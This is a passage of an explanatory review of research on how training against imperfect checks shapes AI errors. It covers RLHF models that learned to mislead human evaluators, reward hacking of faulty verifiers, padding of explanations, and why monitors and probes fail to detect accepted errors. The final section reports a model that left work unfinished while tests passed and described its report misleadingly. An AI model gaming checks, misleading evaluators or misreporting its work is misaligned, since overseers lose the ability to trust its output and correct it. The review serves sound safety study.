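An automated judge can replace a person in checking whether a source is on the right topic, since Verma's judges caught at least 93% of citations to unrelated cases. It can also compare systems. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the human assessors ranked 45 submissions in a similar order (rank correlations above 0.79), even though they disagreed on nearly half of the individual labels. Errors on individual citations can average out over many citations, unless the judge is more lenient towards some systems than others.

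For single citations, a judge is more useful for choosing what a person should read than for giving the final verdict. Suppose 16 of 100 citations lack support, which is close to the rate that Jeong's main judge found. At the acceptance rates from Leung and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini would flag about 29 citations, including 14 of the 16 unsupported ones. A careful reader could then find those 14 by reading only the sources for the flagged citations. If the unsupported citations were more like Verma's wrong pages, 40% of which GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning accepted, about six of the 16 would go unread.

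## How checks and training change the mix of errors

*Filtering* changes the mix of errors without changing the model that produces them. For example, if an overseer removes every citation that a judge flags, the bad citations that remain are the ones the judge accepted. *Training* on a check's verdicts changes the model itself, making some kinds of output more common and others less common. In *adaptation*, a system behaves differently because it can tell what the overseer checks. Any of the three can leave an overseer with errors that are mostly hard to catch, so people easily mistake one for another.

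### Filtering

Suppose a model writes 1,000 citations, of which 810 are correct, 40 are fabricated and 150 are misattributed. An existence check catches 95% of the fabrications and accepts everything else. It removes 38 citations, and the remaining 962 contain 152 errors. The check raises misattributions from 79% of the errors to 99%, although their number stays at 150.

The check was still worth running, since it cut the error rate from 19.0% to 15.8%. But someone who compared only the errors in finished reports might conclude that the model had learned to disguise its mistakes. To rule that out, the overseer has to count misattributions per 1,000 citations before the check removes anything. In this example the count is 150 with or without the check.

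Running similar checks in a row makes the effect stronger. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses systems that return an answer only if several checks all accept it, and assumes that each wrong answer has its own chance of passing a check. An error with a 10% chance of passing each check gets through three checks one time in a thousand, while an error with a 95% chance gets through 86% of the time. Extra checks therefore quickly remove the errors that each check usually catches and leave those that the checker nearly always accepts. A checker can do well on other errors and still accept most of those that a particular model tends to make, so the paper argues that acceptance rates have to be measured on that model's own errors. Leung and colleagues tested their judges on planted errors, which don't meet this requirement.

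Choosing the best of several outputs is also a form of filtering, and its results can look like those of training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judge models scored 16 candidate programs for each task. The highest-scoring candidates did much better with the judge than in software tests. The researchers had seen the same inflation after training against a judge, but here no model had changed. A gap between a judge's scores and the truth alone therefore does not show that training taught a model to fool the judge.

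### Training as a reweighting of outputs

Developers often train a model to earn reward while penalizing it for moving away from its starting point. The quantity they maximize is

average reward − b × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number b is the price of moving, so a smaller b means more optimization pressure. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the solution for a model that can take on any probabilities at all:

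new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / b)

Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it for their own problems in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it later.

Under this formula, training multiplies the ratio of the probabilities of two kinds of output by exp(d/b), where d is the difference between their rewards. If they earn the same reward, the ratio doesn't change.

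Suppose that a check accepts every correct output, and that 70% of a model's outputs are correct, 15% contain errors that the check catches, and 15% contain errors that it misses. Under strong pressure the catchable errors disappear and the other outputs keep their ratio of 70 to 15, which gives 82% correct outputs and 18% uncaught errors. An overseer would get the same mix by sampling from the untrained model and discarding whatever the check rejected. Dymetman proves that this holds for any pass/fail check as b approaches zero, and calls the result the filtered model.

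Training did some good here, raising the share of correct outputs by 12 percentage points. Uncaught errors also rose, from 15 to 18 per 100 outputs, but only because fewer outputs were rejected. Correct outputs and uncaught errors both increased as a result, and nothing favoured the errors over correct work.

### When uncaught errors gain on correct work

Most checks also reject some correct outputs. Suppose the check accepts 95% of correct outputs, 10% of catchable errors and 98% of uncaught errors, and that each kind's average reward equals its acceptance rate. The table shows the results of the formula for the same starting mix.

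| Pressure | Correct | Catchable errors | Uncaught errors | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 15% | 15% | 82.7% |
| b = 1 | 76% | 7% | 17% | 89.6% |
| b = 0.3 | 80% | 1% | 19% | 94.7% |
| b = 0.1 | 78% | under 0.1% | 22% | 95.7% |
| b = 0.02 | 51% | under 0.1% | 49% | 96.5% |
| b = 0.01 | 19% | under 0.1% | 81% | 97.4% |

At first, more pressure improves the model, because it removes the errors the check can catch faster than it favours the ones the check misses. The share of correct outputs peaks at about 80% and then falls below half, while the pass rate rises throughout. An overseer who watched only the pass rate would think the model was still improving.

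A three-point difference in acceptance has this effect because the formula divides the difference by b. At b = 0.02, the ratio of uncaught errors to correct outputs grows by a factor of exp(0.03/0.02), or about 4.5. If the difference were reversed, with the check accepting 98% of correct outputs and 95% of uncaught errors, the same pressure would leave 95% of the outputs correct.

Even if a check misses an error, training will favour that error over correct work only if the check accepts it more often than it accepts correct work. This can happen when some feature of correct work makes the checker more likely to reject it. A rater may prefer a confident wrong claim to a correct one with careful qualifications. A support judge that sees only the first cited passage may favour a simple, less accurate sentence over an accurate one that draws on two passages.

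An average acceptance rate for all wrong answers can hide this danger. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a common training method called GRPO, in which a model writes a group of answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. They assume that all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance. The outcome then depends on

J = acceptance rate of correct answers − acceptance rate of wrong answers

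If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and an unreliable check only slows this down. If J is negative, wrong answers take over.

In the example above, the check accepts 54% of wrong answers on average before training, so J is 0.41 and training looks safe. But training first removes the errors that the check can catch. The check accepts 98% of the wrong answers that remain, and J falls to −0.03. Rad and colleagues allow for J to change during training, and say that their equation gives only the direction at each moment. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly conclude that a check's error rate matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce an error that passes.

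### Errors that are easier to produce

An uncaught error can also become more common when the check accepts it no more often than correct work, if the model is more likely to produce that error than any single correct response. Some developers train without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that, when GRPO is used this way, the correct response that was most likely at the start eventually displaces other correct responses with the same reward. An error that the check always accepts earns that reward too, so the same result should apply to it. Suppose a question has three correct responses, each with different reasoning and a starting probability of 20%, and one uncaught error with a starting probability of 25%. The correct responses have a combined probability of 60%, but the error is the most likely single response, so it would eventually displace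 them.

Keeping the penalty doesn't always prevent such a collapse, because a real model usually cannot match the filtered model exactly. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of which the check accepts. The filtered model would give those three 20%, 44% and 36%. One attainable model comes close to these proportions but produces rejected outputs 7% of the time. Another produces rejected outputs only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on the third output. Under strong enough pressure to pass the check, the second model scores higher.

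If the third output were an uncaught error, that error would have grown from 18% of the starting model's outputs to 88%. If it were correct, the collapse would have improved the model. The check's verdicts do not determine which of these happens. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments consistent with this, in which the harm from wrongly accepted behaviour depended mainly on how common the behaviour was at the start and how closely it was associated with correct answers.

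### How the share of accepted errors grows

The reweighting formula lets each output's probability change separately, but a language model's outputs all depend on the same parameters, so making one kind of answer more likely also affects others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* using *gradient flow*, an idealized form of training that moves the parameters continuously in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. They assume that the check never changes and accepts every correct output. They call any accepted error a "hack", whether or not the model was trying to exploit the check.

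Let P(C) and P(U) be the probabilities of correct outputs and uncaught errors, p the pass rate, and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Let **c**, **u** and **r** be the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make correct outputs, uncaught errors and rejected outputs more likely. (Each is the gradient of the logarithm of that group's probability.) Then

growth rate of log(P(U) / P(C)) = p(1 − p) × [(**u** − **c**)·(**c** − **r**) + q|**u** − **c**|²]

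When the bracket is positive, uncaught errors become more common relative to correct outputs. Moya and colleagues call its first term leakage. Leakage is positive if the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours uncaught errors over correct outputs. For example, a model trained on working links might learn to cite famous papers, which almost always exist. That would increase correct citations relative to fabricated ones, but it could increase misattributions even more. Leakage can also be negative, if learning to avoid rejected outputs helps the model avoid uncaught errors.

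The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It arises because uncaught errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. Other things being equal, the larger that share is, the stronger the pressure to increase it further. This does not imply runaway growth, because the directions change as the model learns.

In the simplest case, there are three possible outputs, one of each kind, and training can adjust each one's score separately. The growth rate reduces to (1 − p) × (P(U) − P(C)), so the more common accepted kind grows relative to the other. Starting from 70% correct outputs and 15% uncaught errors, the ratio of correct outputs to uncaught errors would rise, whereas the penalized optimum would keep it fixed. The 82% and 18% in the first example therefore describe one idealized kind of training and don't predict the result of every method.

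The share of errors among accepted outputs can grow even as the model produces more correct outputs. In the table above, correct outputs and accepted errors both become more common between b = 1 and b = 0.3, because both replace rejected outputs. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls only when the loss from the higher share of errors among accepted outputs outweighs the gain from fewer rejections.

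### What the check's verdicts cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that an overseer will spot uncaught errors from the training record alone, even if that record includes every prompt, output, verdict and parameter update.

The proof divides the accepted outputs into two groups, A and B, and compares two possible worlds. In the first, the outputs in A are correct and those in B are wrong. In the second, the reverse is true. The check accepts both groups in both worlds, so its verdicts, the training updates and the records are the same in each. A monitor that labels the outputs in A as correct is right in the first world and wrong in the second.

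The same argument applies to any automatic correction based on the record. A correction that makes the outputs in B rarer removes errors in the first world but correct work in the second. More verdicts from the same check don't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds. Detection also fails, because the record looks the same whether some accepted outputs are wrong or none are, and an alarm based on it would go off equally often.

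A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't solve this problem, because it limits how far the model can move but not in which direction. If the divergence from the starting model is K, the probability of uncaught errors can differ from its starting value by at most √(K/2). In the first example, with b = 1, the bound that Moya and colleagues derive still allows a change of up to 27 percentage points. If training has already made the model more accurate, the penalty can even do harm by pulling the model back and undoing the improvement.

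These results concern guarantees, so a monitor may still succeed on a particular task if it has other information about what is correct. For instance, a log of existence checks would never have exposed the ophthalmology citation in Jeong's benchmark, but the paper's title did.

*Audits*, which determine whether selected accepted outputs are correct, supply such information. Moya and colleagues use them to add a correction to training that lowers the probability of the errors found. They remove the part of the correction that would slow the growth of the pass rate. The correction then has no immediate effect on the pass rate, so any probability it takes from errors goes to correct outputs.

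The guarantee holds only if the correction is stronger than the pull towards errors and the audits cover every uncaught error the model produces. Partial audits can work if their findings move training in roughly the right direction. This happened in a small test, where auditing a quarter of accepted outputs raised final correctness from 2.2% to 95.2%. Random selection can give an estimate that is right on average if every accepted output has some chance of being audited. With few audits, though, the estimate may be so noisy that a single correction makes things worse.

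### Adaptation

Training on a check can change a model even if the model's only information about the check is the rewards it receives. To adapt to a check, a system needs some evidence of what the overseer will look at, such as an instruction, a tool or past experience, but its parameters don't have to change. Adaptation can be helpful, as when Rao and colleagues gave models a link checker and the models proposed fewer dead links. It is harmful when the system spends less effort on whatever the overseer doesn't check.

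*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models this as a problem of dividing limited effort. The overseer evaluates only some dimensions of the work's quality, so an agent that responds to the evaluation puts less effort into the others than the overseer would want. The paper builds on a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers move effort away from tasks that are hard to measure.

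Suppose an agent divides its effort between finding working links and reading the pages behind them. Both matter equally, and returns to effort on each are logarithmic, a standard way to model diminishing returns. If the agent gives reading half the weight it gives links, reading gets a third of the effort instead of half. Unlike filtering, this shift creates new misattributions, because the agent reads less than it would if nobody checked the links.

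An overseer can try to separate the effects by looking at a system's raw output, before any filter. If filtering is the only effect, the raw output contains the same errors whether or not the check is in use. If training on the check has changed the model, the raw output differs from the earlier model's, and the difference remains when the check is switched off. If the system is adapting, its behaviour changes when the overseer tells it, or otherwise indicates, that the check is on or off. This last comparison is not conclusive, because a system may take the announcement itself as a sign that it is being tested.

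### Do errors collect where reviewers miss them?

Bowkis and colleagues claim that, on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, training on human feedback leaves the errors reviewers are least likely to catch. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people's judgement of them is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much one can learn about a large model's safety from an experiment on a smaller one. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued training pressure could make the errors harder and harder to spot.

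The weakest form of the claim is almost certainly true: if reviewers reject the errors they notice, most of the remaining errors will be ones they tend to miss. This follows from filtering alone and applies equally to human researchers whose papers go through peer review. It does not imply that training on feedback makes AI systems produce more uncaught errors.

A stronger claim is that training makes uncaught errors more common relative to correct work. According to the analysis above, this requires judges to accept those errors more often than correct work, or the model to produce them more easily. The claim therefore depends on how judgement is "systematically flawed". If judges can't tell a sound inference from an unsound one, both earn the same reward, and the penalized optimum leaves their ratio unchanged. If judges prefer the unsound inference, perhaps because it is simpler or gives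 a more definite answer, training will favour it. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect flawed judgement, but they do not establish how often judges prefer unsound inferences.

The main evidence against the stronger claim comes from code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports training three small models against software tests that accept some wrong programs. Over 400 steps, the share of rewarded programs that failed a stricter set of tests did not grow, and the untrained models were already producing the same kinds of wrong output. All passing programs earn the same reward, so training could favor the correct ones only indirectly. However, in 12–14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the stricter tests, so training rewarded only suspect code in those groups.

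This result counts against the idea that training on any imperfect check will multiply the errors that the check misses. It is much weaker evidence about human feedback, because people may favor polished programs over clumsy ones in a way that software tests do not. The models also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models trained for longer might find errors that these models never produced.

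Errors can also become harder to catch as models become more capable. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared models of different strength and found that judges rejected fewer of the stronger models' wrong answers. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, so the wrong solution looked well structured. A newer model's errors may therefore be harder to catch because the model is more capable, rather than because it was trained on a judge's approval.

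Bowkis and colleagues list several causes besides optimization pressure. AI systems may make mistakes that no human researcher would make and that reviewers do not think to look for. In their example, an agent names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI systems can also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and copies of one model can repeat the same mistake across many papers. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are still relatively easy to catch, but they expect this to change as tasks become harder to check.

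To isolate the effect of optimization pressure, researchers would have to train copies of one model under different amounts of it, then use a more thorough check to count the errors that the training check misses in each copy's unfiltered outputs. They would also have to measure how often the training check accepts correct work. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the missed errors became more common because the check accepted them more often than correct work or because the model could produce them more easily.

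## Experiments on whether training favours errors that checks miss

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment close to this design. People judged the outputs of small language models before and after training on rewards that imitate human judgement. The tasks had known answers, so the researchers could tell when someone had accepted a wrong output.

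### Training against human judgement

In one task, the model answered a reading comprehension question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. It chose between the correct answer and the wrong answer that had tempted the most people, and argued for its choice. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

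Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They trained both to imitate example solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. For reading, they compared two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people who judged answers and arguments without a time limit. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' replies.

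The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot had checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, better than actual correctness did (0.49) and nearly as well as the verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

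Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run their own tests on the programs. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct judgements and did not tell the evaluators which model had written each output.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
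|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. If we treat correctness as constant, the figures imply that evaluators accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 after training, but no more correct ones. With the task-specific reading reward, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and 5 fewer correct ones.

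The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that training fixed the easy questions and left errors on harder ones. In the reading task, it also rules out a switch to a more plausible wrong answer, because each question had only one. People were judging two arguments for the same false conclusion, and they found the trained model's argument more convincing.

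The evaluators also put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on reading answers from both models, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71–90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so the result is not due to a few easily misled people.

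As controls, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness in both the programming and reading tasks. These models' outputs became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than in the main experiment. The programming control is more informative because it differed from the main experiment only in how many tests a program had to pass. In the main experiment, a program that passed only the easy tests earned the same reward as a correct one, and the flawed kind is easier to write. In the reading control, the reward did not depend on the models' arguments, so it is unsurprising that the arguments stayed unconvincing.

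### How the wrong outputs changed

Both reading models invented evidence, but the original model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model supported one wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics presented as quotations, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. For other questions, the trained model picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour the wrong answer. Its arguments were also more consistent. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily.

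Invented quotations resemble fabricated citations because a program could catch them by searching the passage for the quoted words. Real fragments of the passage that don't support the answer are more like misattributions and would pass that search. Wen and colleagues give examples of both but did not count either kind before and after training, so their study does not show whether training replaced one with the other.

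Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test, but after training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. These programs also crashed less often on unusual inputs, which was the kind of error evaluators tended to look for first.

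The reward directly explains why these programs passed simple tests, but it explains the tangled code less directly, because both clear and confusing code can pass two tests. Readability may have declined during training simply because nothing rewarded it.

### How far the result carries

The reading evaluators had three minutes to judge an argument about a 5,000-token passage, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed. They had to skim the passage and rely on the model's argument. With the task-specific reward, they ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than guessing. An answer of "not sure" counted as a rejection, which added some errors on correct outputs. The experiment therefore shows how people judge an argument when they cannot check its source properly. People who could read the whole passage might have resisted the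 trained model's arguments better.

It is also unclear how much of the passage the model received, a problem that does not affect the programming result. Wen and colleagues list the training input as the question and the answer options, without the passage, and Llama 2 can process only about 4,000 tokens at once. Some arguments contained text from the passage, so the model may have received part of it. If it often lacked the relevant lines, training could do little to make its answers more accurate, and making its arguments more persuasive was the easiest way to increase reward.

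These were small models from 2023. Results from them show that a fairly standard training method can make wrong outputs more convincing without anybody intending it, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current systems. A more capable model can get approval by solving more of the problems, which would weaken the effect, but it can also write better arguments for the answers it still gets wrong, which would strengthen it.

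Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong outputs with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the method did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a detector built for deliberate deception will find errors that became convincing as a side effect of training.

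### Training against faulty automatic checks

Automatic checks allow more controlled experiments because researchers can introduce an error into the check and see how it affects training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a perfect check, both models improved from about 20% of answers correct to about 90%. The researchers then made the check faulty in several ways.

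| Fault in the check | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, usually with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, with a similar final result |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Rises, then stalls below the level reached with a perfect check |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite opening word | Rises, then stalls |
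| Accepts any answer containing a certain word associated with computer code | Falls almost to zero |

When the check accepted near misses, nearly all of the model's wrong answers passed by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from. A citation check that tests only whether the source is on topic could have the same effect, because once every source is on topic, the reward no longer distinguishes good citations from bad ones.

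The two trigger words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. The polite word usually opened an ordinary worked solution, so the model kept reasoning correctly. The code word led the model to write code and then make up its output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the code word, compared with 85.6% under a perfect check.

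A check that makes fewer errors can even do more damage. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the check that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the correct answer. The narrower check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but final accuracy was worse, especially for one of the models. The narrower check seems to have pushed the model to overshoot or undershoot consistently, whereas the original had accepted errors in both directions.

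The opposite fault, rejecting correct answers, did surprisingly little harm. When the check rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector. Accuracy then improved, though later than usual, because the models could escape the false rejections but still had to get the sums right to earn a reward.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect check for some of the training steps. Using it for 10% of steps was enough to turn a stall into a delay, but preventing the collapse took 50%. In most cases the models kept producing the pattern that the faulty check accepted, and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

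### From planted faults to real ones

Researchers planted all of those faults, but the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed include many checks with faults nobody planted, and the pattern is broadly similar. Random mistakes often do little harm. A Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. However, a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

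Faults are much more dangerous when a model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment, a judge model tended to accept a stock opening phrase with no answer after it, and after training, about 94% of the model's outputs were that phrase. With a different judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

Anyone would spot these errors at once. Training against a check favours whatever the check accepts and the model can produce easily, and an empty output is easier to produce than a subtle mistake. Training leads to errors that are hard for people to see only if the check, or someone watching the training, rules out cruder ones. The outputs in Wen and colleagues' experiment were convincing because the rewards resembled human judgement.

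Some of the reviewed results come closer to subtle errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained on medical questions, with a judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria. As training went on, the judge credited answers with meeting more criteria. With a weak judge, the share of these new credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%, the kind of growth in accepted errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. A strong judge showed no such trend, but other judges that did not use the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so better marking could not make up for a poor list of criteria.

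In another experiment, researchers trained models against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The trained models' outputs fooled both these judges and the stronger judge used as the reference. An overseer who relied on the stronger judge to measure the damage would have underestimated it.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, trained a model to write programs, using scores from a reward model that had learned to predict whether programs work. When the reward model stayed fixed, its scores kept rising while the programs' real success, measured by running them, fell by 90%. When the researchers retrained the reward model during the run, using real results for 10% of outputs, the final success rate was six times as high. The same amount of retraining on another model's verdicts helped less.

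The same researchers found that a judge can end up with bad outputs even when the model is not trying to fool it. When they instructed a model to write programs that would persuade the judge, the judge's scores did not rise. Selecting from existing honest attempts was enough to produce large gaps between the judge's scores and the test results.

Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of systems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most dealt with mathematics, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several of the main results come from a single run. Qwen models can also behave oddly. One improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones, and researchers still disagree about why. If an experiment finds that a faulty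 reward is harmless in a Qwen model, that result may therefore depend more on what the model already knew than on the reward.

### When extra material costs nothing

A check that looks only for missing material can encourage a model to include too much. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this with a 4-billion-parameter model that explained decisions made by access rules. The rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features settled each decision. A good explanation cites all of those features and no others.

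Training on an exact score for the explanations raised that score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs, measured on rules the model had not seen in training. The researchers then trained on a check of whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. In one run, the trained model scored 0.940 on the new check, but its exact score fell to 0.667. In a second run, the exact score ended at 0.639. The number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, although three had settled the decision.

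This check gives full marks to any explanation that includes the right features, even if it is padded with others. A model that isn't sure which features matter is more likely to include all the right ones if it cites more, so padding passes more often than trying to be precise. This meets the theory's condition for training to favour an error over correct work, which is that the check accepts the error more often.

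The study compared several other faulty checks. One tested only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Nearly every output passed it immediately, and 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. A check based on slightly outdated rules and a language model acting as judge both did little harm. They scored some explanations wrongly, but training depended on the ranking, and they usually ranked better explanations above worse ones.

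Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the results of their first set of runs with a formula:

loss in true score ≈ k × s × u

Here, s is the probability that the check scores the worse of two explanations higher, and u is the share of training steps in which the outputs' rewards differ. The factor k was about 1.8 for checks that score explanations too high and 0.8 for checks that score them too low. An overseer can estimate s before training by running the check on pairs of explanations whose quality is known.

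The formula's numbers did not replicate when the researchers repeated the work with different software and a second family of models. The check that rewarded padding lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, and the drop was clear in seven. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original work, and several planned attempts to explain the difference failed. Checks that score too high still did more harm than checks that score too low, by a factor that could be anywhere from 1 to 10.

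A similar problem could arise with citations, although the features in these explanations are reasons rather than papers. If a support check tests whether the sources listed after a sentence together contain its claim, each extra source improves the chance of passing. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that any such reward also penalize irrelevant reasons.

The tests used to train AI agents have a related gap, because they can accept work that includes unrequested actions. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examined AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. One task asks the agent to request money from three coworkers who have not paid for a dinner. Abrich sent the last coworker the same request twice, and the tests still passed. Duplicate actions passed in all six tasks built from two templates, although the tests rejected all 168 runs in which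 Abrich had left out work or changed a value. In WorkArena, a set of office tasks in a web browser, the check accepted all 36 runs that filled in an unrequested field when the check ran only after the form was submitted.

Three published training methods use tasks that include the payment request, and all would give the duplicate full reward. Abrich argues that training would therefore neither correct nor encourage the error. Abrich did not train a model to test this, but the prediction agrees with Zhang's finding that the share of suspect programs did not grow when small models trained on leaky software tests.

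The prediction may not hold for an agent that is unsure whether its first request went through. If the agent does nothing, it risks failing the test because the request is missing, but the test doesn't penalise it for sending the request again. Training could then reward careless repetition for the same reason it rewarded padding. In Abrich's tests, adding a count of the requests caught the repeats without rejecting any correct run.

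### Errors before and after training in optimization modelling

None of these experiments sorted a large sample of a model's errors by type before and after training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective*, for a model that turns practical problems, such as scheduling a factory, into equations for a solver. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, mostly rewarding it for reaching the correct final value. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 62.7%.

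Three experts then labelled the main error in each of 300 wrong answers from before training and 300 from after. The table shows six of the 16 error types. The last two columns give a rough estimate of how often each type occurred, calculated by multiplying its share of the labelled errors by the overall error rate.

| Main error | Share of errors before | Share of errors after | Per 100 problems before | Per 100 problems after |
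|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong terms in the objective | 12.8% | 4.2% | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Wrong type of variable | 11.8% | 7.1% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Wrong decision variables | 12.1% | 15.5% | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Wrong constraint | 11.8% | 15.5% | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Missing decision variables | 4.4% | 10.6% | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Advanced technique for constraints missing or misused | 1.0% | 11.7% | 0.5 | 4.4 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as a shift from surface errors to deeper ones and take it as a sign of better reasoning. For some error types, however, only the share increased. The model made slightly fewer wrong-constraint errors per problem, but these grew as a share of all errors because other types fell faster. Misattributions likewise become a larger share of the remaining errors after a filter removes fabrications.

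Missing variables and errors with advanced techniques seem to have become more common in absolute terms, not just as a share of all errors. One likely reason is that the experts gave each answer only one label. If an answer had a basic mistake and also misused an advanced technique, they may have labelled it by the basic mistake. Once training removed the basic mistakes, the labels would start to record the other errors, even if the model had been making them all along. The improved model may also attempt advanced techniques it would not have tried before.

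Liu and colleagues also collected the original model's frequent errors and generated practice problems to target them, so it is not surprising that some of these errors became rarer.

The training check probably did not miss these errors. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if its final value differed from the correct one, and the training reward used the same comparison. Wrong equations that happened to give the right value would have counted as correct. The result therefore shows that errors can become more sophisticated as a model improves, even when the check catches all of them. To find out whether training favoured errors that the check accepts, someone would have to examine the equations behind a sample of the answers that passed.

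### Work that looks finished

Some people who use AI systems every day report a pattern like the one Wen and colleagues found. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes models that skip the harder parts of a task, report that they have finished and play down the problems. His impression is that models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it, especially where the work is hard to check.

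In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

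Greenblatt also had other copies of the model review the work. Their reviews were reasonably accurate in simple cases, but confident write-ups sometimes misled them, and they were more likely to miss cheating when they weren't told what kind to look for. Attempts that involved cheating could look better to a reviewer than honest attempts that had achieved more.

Greenblatt attributes most of this to training that rewarded models for appearing to succeed on hard-to-check tasks. This is plausible, but the observations can't test it. They come mainly from one person's work with two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on unusually long and difficult tasks that the models often handled without supervision. Greenblatt says that these conditions probably make the problem more common, and that it is often unclear whether a model was misreporting its work or had failed to notice a mistake. The observations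 also include no count of errors and no comparison with the same model before training.

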